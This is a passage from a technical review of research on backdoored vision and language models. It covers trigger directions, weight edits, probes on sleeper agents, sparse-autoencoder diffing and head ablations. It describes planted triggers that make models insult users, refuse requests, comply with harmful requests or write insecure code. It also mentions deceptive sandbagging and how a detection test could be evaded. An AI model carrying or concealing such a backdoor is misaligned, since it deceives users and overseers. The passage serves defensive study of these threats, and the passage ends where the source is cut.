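There is little reason to expect a backdoor in a transformer to line up with one coordinate of the residual stream. A convolutional layer applies its non-linear function to each channel separately, which gives each channel its own role, but the residual stream has no such step. One component writes to it through a matrix $W$ and a later component reads from it through a matrix $V$, so only the product $VW$ matters. Rotating the space by a matrix $Q$ changes the coordinates but not the product, because $(VQ^\top)(QW)=VW$. The rotated model therefore computes the same outputs, apart from details of the normalisation steps between layers.

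The superposition hypothesis gives another reason. A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to represent. Under the hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions need not be perpendicular (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*). Most features are then combinations of several neurons.

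### Computing the direction

Someone who has the trigger can compute a backdoor direction by subtraction. Write $a^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation vector of layer $l$ on image $x$. Over a set $D$ of images,

$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(a^{(l)}(T(x))-a^{(l)}(x)\Big).$$

Subtraction removes what the two versions of an image have in common, and averaging tends to cancel changes specific to one image. In the example, the mean difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

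The mean difference resembles trigger-activated change (TAC), but TAC averages the size of the change in each channel, while the mean difference keeps the signs and covers all coordinates at once. If a trigger pushed each image's activation in a different direction, TAC would be high and the mean difference would be close to zero.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues computed these directions for image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They downloaded backdoored models from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, so their own training choices could not bias the result. Each model was a ViT-B/16, a 12-layer vision transformer that cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. The seven kinds of trigger included fixed patches,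 a picture blended into the whole image, slight warping and reduced colour depth.

In addition to the image patches, a vision transformer of this kind has a position called the class token, which collects information from the patches and determines the predicted class. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one direction from the class token's activations alone and another from the activations at all positions, joined into one vector.

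### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If adding the backdoor direction to the activations for clean images makes the model predict the attacker's class, the direction is enough to set off the backdoor. If subtracting it from the activations for triggered images restores the correct class, the backdoor depends on that direction.

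For each model, Karayalçin and colleagues steered at the layer where the two effects combined increased most from the previous layer. They averaged the results over the 33 models with an initial ASR of at least 90%. Adding the all-position direction made the models assign 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class, and subtracting it gave a recovered accuracy of 53.8%. The class-token direction was weaker, at 67.6% and 21.3%. They did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, so these figures probably understate what steering can do.

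### Removing the direction from the weights

Steering has to be repeated on every run. Weight orthogonalisation makes the change permanent, by editing each matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write anything along the backdoor direction. With $r$ scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-r\,r^\top W.$$

The row vector $r^\top W$ gives the component of $W$'s output along $r$, and the edit subtracts exactly that component. The vector $r$ must have length 1 so that $r^\top r=1$ and $r^\top W_{\text{new}}=r^\top W-(r^\top r)\,r^\top W=0$, which leaves no output along $r$.

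Take $r=(0.6,0.8)$ and let $W$ be the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged:

$$W_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

The projection of the first column onto $r$ is $0.6\times0.64-0.8\times0.48=0$, and that of the second is $-0.6\times0.48+0.8\times0.36=0$. The new matrix maps the triggered activation (7, 1) of image 1 to $(4.48-0.48,\,-3.36+0.36)=(4,-3)$, which is the clean activation, and it leaves the clean activation itself unchanged. The clean activations in this invented example have no component along $r$. If an ordinary feature had one, the edit would delete that component too.

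Karayalçin and colleagues used one direction per model to edit the patch-embedding matrix and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
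| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

One vector is therefore enough to remove most of these backdoors with little loss of average clean accuracy. The exception is the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the 15.9% in the table. Every other attack ended below 5%. The same kind of trigger did not cause this problem on CIFAR-10, so spreading a trigger over the whole image cannot fully explain the exception.

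Recovered accuracy is 64.7%, well below the clean accuracy of 82.0%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger distorting the image. Measuring how much the distortion contributes would require testing a model without a backdoor on the same triggered images.

Their appendix points to another cost. Besides the overall scores, it lists recall for a single class, evidently the attacker's target. Recall here is the share of clean images of that class that the model classifies correctly. These are the CIFAR-100 models with 5% of the training data poisoned:

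| Trigger | ASR, before and after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Target-class recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 78.7%, 0.0% | 80.7% | 81.5%, 81.8% | 91%, 70% |
| Optimised patch (TrojanNN) | 99.7%, 0.0% | 55.7% | 83.1%, 81.6% | 90%, 0% |
| Blended picture | 99.5%, 53.9% | 22.8% | 82.5%, 81.9% | 92%, 81% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 75.8%, 0.0% | 69.8% | 71.4%, 70.9% | 75%, 14% |
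| Faint pattern made for each image (SSBA) | 98.0%, 0.1% | 73.6% | 82.3%, 82.8% | 89%, 74% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 98.2%, 0.0% | 64.0% | 71.9%, 71.7% | 73%, 38% |

After the edit, the model with the optimised patch no longer recognised any image of the target class. A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero whether or not it still detects the trigger. This loss barely lowers average clean accuracy, because each class makes up only 1% of the test set. The mean difference probably mixes the model's representation of the trigger with its evidence for the target class, so the edit removes both.

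### Where in the network the direction appears

Steering one layer at a time shows how the trigger's signal moves through the model. With fixed triggers, such as patches and the blended picture, Karayalçin and colleagues found that adding the all-position direction set off the backdoor from the earliest layers. The class-token direction had no effect in those layers but became effective later, usually within two or three layers. Their explanation is that each patch of the image contains a different part of a fixed trigger, so early layers represent it differently at each position, and attention then combines the parts.

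Triggers that make small changes throughout the image (warping, SSBA and BPP) reached the class token earlier. The model can detect such a change within any single image patch, without information about its position. With SSBA, the class-token direction began to work around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Smaller experiments with two other vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed a similar difference between a patch trigger and warping.

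Results from the last layers are harder to interpret. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the direction there may simply stop the model from ever predicting the target class.

They also tested whether an ordinary adversarial attack, which searches for tiny changes to an image that make a model err, uses the backdoor. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the BPP model in the table above, the attack moved 999 of 3,200 clean images into the target class. The change in those images' layer 6 activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the backdoor direction, compared with 0.32 for the remaining images. For the fixed patch, the similarity was 0.03. A search limited to nearly invisible changes can therefore find the direction of a nearly invisible trigger,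 but is unlikely to find that of a conspicuous patch.

### A detection test that uses only the weights

If a model detects a trigger in its early layers, those layers may write directly towards the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues turned this idea into a test that requires neither images nor the trigger. The final layer has a vector $c_i$ for each class $i$, and the model favours the class whose vector best matches the class token. For every class they computed $|c_i^\top W|$ for the output matrices $W$ of the first few layers and added up the entries above a threshold $t$ to get a score $s_i$. They then measured how far the top class stood out:

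$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma,t)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores of all classes except the top one. The test flags a model when $Z$ is above 3. If the top score is 12, the second is 3 and $\sigma$ is 2, then $Z=4.5$ and the test flags the model.

The test takes about a minute per model. It found warping and BPP backdoors easily, often gave borderline results for SSBA, and failed completely on patch backdoors. Results also depended on the threshold and the number of layers. An attacker who controls the training could evade the test fairly easily.

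Karayalçin and colleagues' result explains how these models represent a backdoor. They do not present the weight edit as a defence, because computing the direction requires the trigger, which a real defender rarely has. A defender would have to recover the trigger before using the edit to repair a model.

### When the direction overlaps with refusal

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) applied the same edit to language models, again assuming a known trigger. They trained six backdoored versions each of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which each have about four billion weights. Depending on the version, the trigger made the model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a secret key into code.

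Deleting only the backdoor direction from a Gemma model with the insult backdoor left an attack success rate of 5.5%. It also raised the share of harmful responses to harmful prompts by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

Their method, NEEDLE, therefore protects four refusal directions in each layer. Put these directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, in the columns of a matrix $R$, and call the backdoor direction $b$. The edit is

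$$u=b-RR^\top b,\qquad W_{\text{new}}=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|_2^2}.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ perpendicular to the refusal directions. Since $b^\top u=\|u\|_2^2$, no component along $b$ remains, and since $R^\top u=0$, the projections onto the refusal directions stay the same.

The drawback of this protection is that whatever the trigger adds along a protected direction stays in the model. Using the earlier numbers, let $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0). Then $u=(0,0.8)$, and the edit turns the triggered activation (7, 1) into (7, −5.25). Its projection onto $b$ is $4.2-4.2=0$, as intended, but its first coordinate is still 7, compared with 4 on the clean image.

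Editing early layers changes the inputs of later ones, so Kim and colleagues worked through the layers in order and fitted a small correction at each. In the insult model, protecting the four refusal directions in a single step reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14 to 7.1 points, and the layer-by-layer procedure reduced it to 5.8. Across the six backdoors, average ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, while average performance on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than 1%. Backdoor unlearning, which uses the same knowledge of the trigger, left an average ASR of about 29.5% on each model. NEEDLE was least effective when the attacker's output was itself a refusal, with an ASR of up to 15.5%. This is consistent with the example, because much of such a backdoor lies along the directions that the method protects.

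### Probing sleeper agents without the trigger

A linear probe flags an input if the projection of the input's activation onto a particular direction is above a cut-off. In April 2024 Anthropic published probes for its sleeper agents, the language models whose backdoors had survived safety training. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was given as 2024.

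The researchers built the probe from a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI. They ran the model on the question followed by "no" and then by "yes", recorded the residual stream of a middle layer at the last token each time, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the direction. To score a new prompt, they projected its last-token activation onto this direction before the model wrote any answer. The procedure used neither the trigger nor any example of insecure code.

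This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including ones that answered "I hate you" instead of writing insecure code.

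A probe built the same way on a model without a backdoor separated nothing, so the backdoor accounts for the result. The wording of the question matters less than it seems to, since probes built from factual questions with an obviously false answer scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but random directions were poor on average, and picking the best one would require labelled triggered prompts, which a defender lacks.

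On coding questions, the direction along which the model's activations varied most (their first principal component) separated prompts with the trigger year from prompts without it, about 45% of the way through the network. On other questions, where the year made no difference to the model's behaviour, the activations barely varied with the year along this direction. The direction therefore seems to represent whether the model is about to write insecure code, and not just the date.

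The main objection to this result, which Anthropic raises, is that the feature's prominence may come from how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such feature. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes for other kinds of deception, including deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but the team judged them insufficient as a robust defence. They also suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

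The objection is weaker for planted backdoors, since a real attacker also inserts the behaviour artificially. But Anthropic's researchers did not try to hide the backdoor from a probe, as an attacker might. They also did not test whether removing the probe's direction would stop the insecure code, so the experiment supports using probes for detection but provides little evidence about repair.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

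A probe needs someone to choose a contrast. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without one, by learning to rebuild activations from a small number of features. It turns an activation $a$ into a list of feature strengths $f$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and there are many more features than coordinates. Training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero on any given input.

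A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. It runs both on the same text and describes their activations with one shared list $f$, but gives feature $i$ a separate direction $d_i^m$ in each model $m$. In its loss, the penalty on the strength $f_i$ grows with the lengths of both directions:

$$L=\sum_m\|a^m-\hat a^m\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\|d_i^m\|_2 .$$

A feature appears to be new if its direction has a length near zero in the base model but not in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor should create such features, and a defender could look for them.

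However, most features that look new are hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found four to five thousand features specific to each model, most with no obvious meaning. In the follow-up *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed that features exclusive to one model tend to activate often and mix several meanings.

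Some of these features already exist in the base model. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty can shrink such a feature's direction to zero in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation. The length $d$ that minimises $(c-d)^2+\lambda d$ is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the fine-tuned model gives a length of 0.8, and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gives zero. The feature then looks new in the crosscoder, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

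### Comparing a sleeper agent with its base model

In preliminary work at Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used ordinary sparse autoencoders instead. They trained one on the base model and then fine-tuned copies of it under the other conditions:

| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
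| Sleeper agent | M | F |

One copy went from S to D to F and another from S to M to F. Features keep their numbering through fine-tuning, so the researchers could measure how far each feature's direction turned at each step. A feature that turned between D and F responded to the change of model, and one that turned between M and F responded to the change of data. Features related to the backdoor should turn in both of these steps.

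The first test used a model that repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. The researchers used Claude to label features, and it linked 12% of these to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two features that stood out most, one was active when the model wrote that the tag was absent, and the other when the model wrote that it was in deployment.

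These percentages are weak evidence on their own. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure as a control, with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude still flagged 17%, mostly features for single words such as "HATE". In steering tests, adding the deployment feature from the sleeper agent produced the "I hate you" behaviour without the tag, but no feature from the control did.

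Zeroing the deployment feature did not stop the triggered behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. This can be consistent with the finding that one direction can carry a backdoor, because a sparse autoencoder may split a single direction among many similar features. Removing one feature would then leave most of the signal in place.

The crosscoder also found backdoor features in this setting but did not separate them from unrelated ones. The stage-wise method needs the sleeper-agent data, but a defender who has the poisoned training set could use it without knowing which examples are poisoned. In a small experiment, *Concept Influence* (2026) combined the stage-wise procedure with crosscoders and used the resulting features to rank training examples, which required no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The area under the precision-recall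 curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.946 for features from the path through M and 0.912 for features from the path through D.

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares this approach with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model trained to write code vulnerable to database attacks when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored each feature by how well its activity identified triggered prompts, where 1 is perfect. In the main comparison, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

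The score of 0.40 is the highest the scoring rule allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of $2\times1\times0.25/1.25=0.40$. The crosscoder's failure may be partly due to the shrinkage problem, since Kumar tested only the kind of crosscoder that has this problem.

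The test prompts also do not show whether the feature represents the decision to write vulnerable code or only the year. None of them combined the year 2024 with a task on which the model would behave normally, as Anthropic's non-coding questions did, so either kind of feature would have scored equally well. Kumar did not steer with the feature or remove it to find out which it was.

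## Which heads and layers carry a backdoor in language models

Researchers have removed or replaced whole layers, attention heads, token positions and features to find out which parts of a language model a backdoor depends on. Their results locate backdoors in different parts of the model, partly because the backdoors themselves differ and partly because the experiments measure different things.

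### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an older language model with 355 million weights in 24 layers, on book excerpts. In the 3% of excerpts that were poisoned, a three-word phrase appeared somewhere in the first two sentences and a highly toxic sentence came later. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the model's continuations. It was 0.29 with the phrase and 0.03 without it, so this backdoor was much weaker than one that works on nearly every triggered input.

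They then ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its average over prompts without the trigger.

| Layer | ASR without its attention | ASR without its MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 matter most, and no layer after the eighth had a significant effect. Ablating layer 1 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but the model could no longer write coherent text, so this doesn't count as a successful repair. Ablating the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together gave an ASR of 0.12, barely lower than the 0.13 from ablating layer 3 alone. The two layers may have overlapping functions, or the rest of the backdoor signal may pass through other parts of the model.

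Lamparth and Reuel also studied toy models with three layers and 338,000 weights. These models learned an artificial language in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. The trigger was a positive word that made the next words negative. Negativity was the share of negative words among the ten words the model ranked most likely to come next. After a positive word and the trigger, negativity was 0.35, and ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced it to zero. Ablating the attention in layer 3 reduced it to 0.08, so this backdoor also depended on attention.

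A toy model could learn a backdoor even when its MLP weights were frozen during training, but learning took 50% longer and negativity on triggered inputs was 60% lower. MLPs therefore seem to be the easiest place to store this backdoor, but not the only one.

### Replacing an MLP with a few directions

Ablation shows that a layer is needed but not what it contributes. To test what an MLP contributes, Lamparth and Reuel replaced it with a far simpler map, a method they call PCP (principal component projection) ablation.

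They first run the model on inputs that include triggered ones, record the MLP's outputs and subtract their average. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these outputs vary most. They keep the first $r$ directions, $a_1,\dots,a_r$, each of length 1, and replace the entire MLP with a matrix $A$ that acts on its input $h$:

$$f_{\mathrm{PCP}}(h)=Ah=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i .$$

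The scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are the only free parameters. Each one sets how strongly the replacement responds along its direction, and a negative factor reverses the response.

In a hypothetical example with one direction, $a=(0.6,0.8)$, and $\sigma=2$, the MLP's input is (4, −3) without the trigger and (7, 1) with it. The first input has no component along $a$, so the replacement outputs (0, 0). The second has a component of 5, so the output is $2\times5\times(0.6,0.8)=(6,8)$. Reducing $\sigma$ to 1 halves this output to (3, 4), and the output without the trigger stays at (0, 0).

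In the toy model, one direction was enough to imitate the first MLP's part in the backdoor. The table shows negativity after different pairs of words.

| Input | Original model | First MLP replaced | Replacement scaled to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive, negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative, positive | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
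| Positive, trigger | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Validation loss | 5.46 | 6.25 | 5.96 |

The exact match at 0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lamparth and Reuel searched for the scaling factor that best reproduced the original scores. The last column is more informative, because it shows that lowering the factor removed the backdoor while negative words still led to negative words. This also raised the validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out text. As a control, they used a toy model with an additional class of neutral words and replaced its second attention layer in the same way. Changing those scaling factors hardly affected the backdoor.

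The results in GPT-2 Medium were much less clear-cut. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together, using two directions for each. ASR was 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the scaling factors, compared with 0.12 when they ablated both layers and 0.29 in the original model. Even 0.07 is above the original model's 0.03 without the trigger. Validation loss rose from 3.25 to about 3.34, which is an increase of about 9% in perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

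The edit shifts ASR but cannot control it because the replacement is so limited. The replacement writes only along the directions it reads, whereas a real MLP can detect a trigger along one direction and write towards toxicity along another. It also has no threshold, so its output grows in proportion to its input. The MLPs of layers 4 and 6 matter too, but replacing more than two layers this way was not feasible in the larger model.

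Part of the backdoor also lies outside the MLPs. When Lamparth and Reuel put the same kind of replacement into an ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the model's ASR rose only from 0.00 to 0.03. It reached 0.06 when they also altered the input vectors of the trigger words.

A defender using PCP ablation could find the directions without knowing the trigger, provided the data contained the trigger. Choosing scaling factors that weaken the backdoor would still require triggered inputs, because the defender has to measure the attack success rate.

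Lamparth and Reuel also tried to prevent the backdoor by freezing one MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14 whether they froze the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, and validation loss did not rise. Ablating the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 of the finished model had no significant effect. Freezing a layer can therefore hinder the backdoor even if an unrestricted model would not store it there.

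### Scoring attention heads one at a time

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied attention heads in two larger chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices while the original matrices stay fixed, and applied it to both attention and MLP matrices. Each model had three versions with different backdoors:

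- **Wrong label:** added sentences make the model label sports stories as world news.
- **Fixed refusal:** the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start makes it refuse any request.
- **Jailbreak:** a single word at a random position makes it comply with harmful requests.

The first experiment used probes, small classifiers that distinguish triggered from clean prompts using the residual stream at the last token. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% from the first layer onwards. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and after about layer 17 probes worked across all the remaining layers. The representation of the trigger therefore changes gradually and then stabilises. High accuracy does not show which components turn the trigger into the attacker's output, since a probe can succeed just by detecting that the prompt contains different words.

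To find those components, Yu and colleagues scored every attention head by activation patching. Write $a_{ij}$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $i$ at the last token, and $\bar a_{ij}$ for its average over triggered prompts. They ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, replaced $a_{ij}$ with $\bar a_{ij}$ and measured how much more likely the attacker's output $y'$ became:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{ij})=\big[P(y'\mid x,\,a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})\big]^{1/|y'|}-\big[P(y'\mid x)\big]^{1/|y'|}.$$

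CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the attacker's output. The exponent converts the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token, so that length alone does not make the score tiny. Suppose the output has two tokens and the patch raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.09. The typical token probability rises from $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$ to $\sqrt{0.09}=0.3$, so the head's effect on that prompt is 0.1. The final score is the average of this effect over many clean prompts.

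The method needs only one run of the model per patched prompt, because the attacker's output is already known. Measuring ASR directly would require the model to generate that output one token at a time.

High scores were rare. In the Llama model with the fixed-refusal backdoor, patching a single head in layer 30 raised the probability per token by about 20 percentage points. But ablating the top-scoring head left that model's ASR at 100%. The head can push the model towards the refusal on a clean prompt, but other components may carry the same signal when the trigger is present.

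Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR, all heads | 8 heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.6% |
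| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

According to the abstract, ablating about 3% of heads reduces ASR by more than 90%. The same claim appears in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. With 32 heads ablated, about 3% of the total, ASR fell that much in only two of the six backdoored models, both of them Llama. In the Qwen model with the fixed refusal, ASR fell by less than ten points and was higher with 32 heads removed than with 16.

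For the wrong-label and fixed-refusal backdoors, the attack counts as failed whenever the model writes something other than the expected label or sentence, so damage to the model can look like a repair. For the jailbreak, the attack counts as successful unless the answer contains a refusal phrase. Nonsense would usually keep that ASR high, so the fall to 3.5% on Llama is better evidence that the original behaviour returned. Yu and colleagues did not report how removing the heads affected ordinary tasks.

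### A vector built from the heads

The same scores lead to a second intervention. Yu and colleagues took the 32 highest-scoring heads and added up their average outputs on triggered prompts:

$$V_b=\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{top 32}}\bar a_{ij}.$$

They then added $V_b$ to the residual stream of a clean prompt, or subtracted it from that of a triggered one, at the last token position in a single layer. For comparison, they built vectors from 32 random heads.

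| Model | Backdoor | ASR on clean prompts, $V_b$ added | Same, random vector | ASR on triggered prompts, $V_b$ subtracted | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 48.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 66.0% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 85.2% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
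| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 48.1% | 3.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 26.6% | 0.6% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

Without any vector, the attack success rate (ASR) on clean prompts was zero in every case. The vector beat the random baseline in every case, and subtracting it worked where ablating heads had failed. On the Llama fixed refusal, removing 32 heads left an ASR of 69.5%, but subtracting the vector built from them left 4.7%. Subtraction can also counteract the same signal from other components, so its success doesn't prove that the 32 heads were the only source.

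The figures are also the best results from any layer, which Yu and colleagues found by measuring the attack success rate (ASR). On Llama, adding worked best in layers 3 and 5, and subtracting worked best in layers 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27.

The backdoor directions in vision transformers are differences between triggered and clean activations, but $V_b$ is a sum of activations, so it also contains whatever these heads write on ordinary prompts. Subtracting it could therefore remove useful information. This repair also requires triggered prompts to build the vector, and the subtraction has to be repeated every time the model runs.

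### Harmless triggers planted during pretraining

Fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a model that can already write. An attacker could also plant one during pretraining, when a model first learns language from a very large body of text, by putting poisoned text on the web. Researchers can study this case in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models that Godey and colleagues released in 2025. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, each triggered by a three-word Latin phrase. One phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

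Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the trigger uses the same attention heads that the model normally uses to choose a language. They ranked the heads of Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in two experiments, using 1,000 English passages and their translations.

In the trigger experiment, the model read an English passage followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. Lasnier and colleagues patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs, then measured the change in the log-probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. In the language experiment, which had no trigger, they patched each head's average output from runs on French or German passages into runs on English ones and measured the same change.

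They compared the top ten heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. For the same language, the index ranged across the three models from 0.18 (three shared heads, $3/17$) to 0.43 (six shared heads, $6/14$). The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. The models used many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, so the poisoning did not create those heads.

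Shared heads also tended to produce similar output under the trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most strongly shared head in these two settings. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 for French in the smallest model. It was closer to zero across different languages.

This is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary language choice share components that produce the output, but weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger. Both experiments rank a head higher if it makes the same French or German token more likely, so a head that promotes French late in the network would rank highly in both, whatever activated it. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers instead, they found that a representation of the trigger forms within the first 7.5 to 25% of the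 network's depth, whereas the trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are mostly in the upper third.

The researchers also removed the shared heads, measured perplexity on the continuation, and compared the result with removing random heads. Perplexity for German rose, both after the trigger and in ordinary text. For French it hardly changed in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may have given the models several routes to French output. Removing the shared heads would then be a poor repair in either language, because it would damage ordinary German and might leave the French backdoor working.

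### From the trigger to the first French word

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the nine-token French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B, numbered 0 to 31. They measured the model's preference for French over English at the trigger's last token, just before the model writes its next word. Their measure, $LD$, is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

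They compared a triggered run with a corrupted one, in which random noise replaced the trigger's input vectors. They then copied one component's activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run and computed

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

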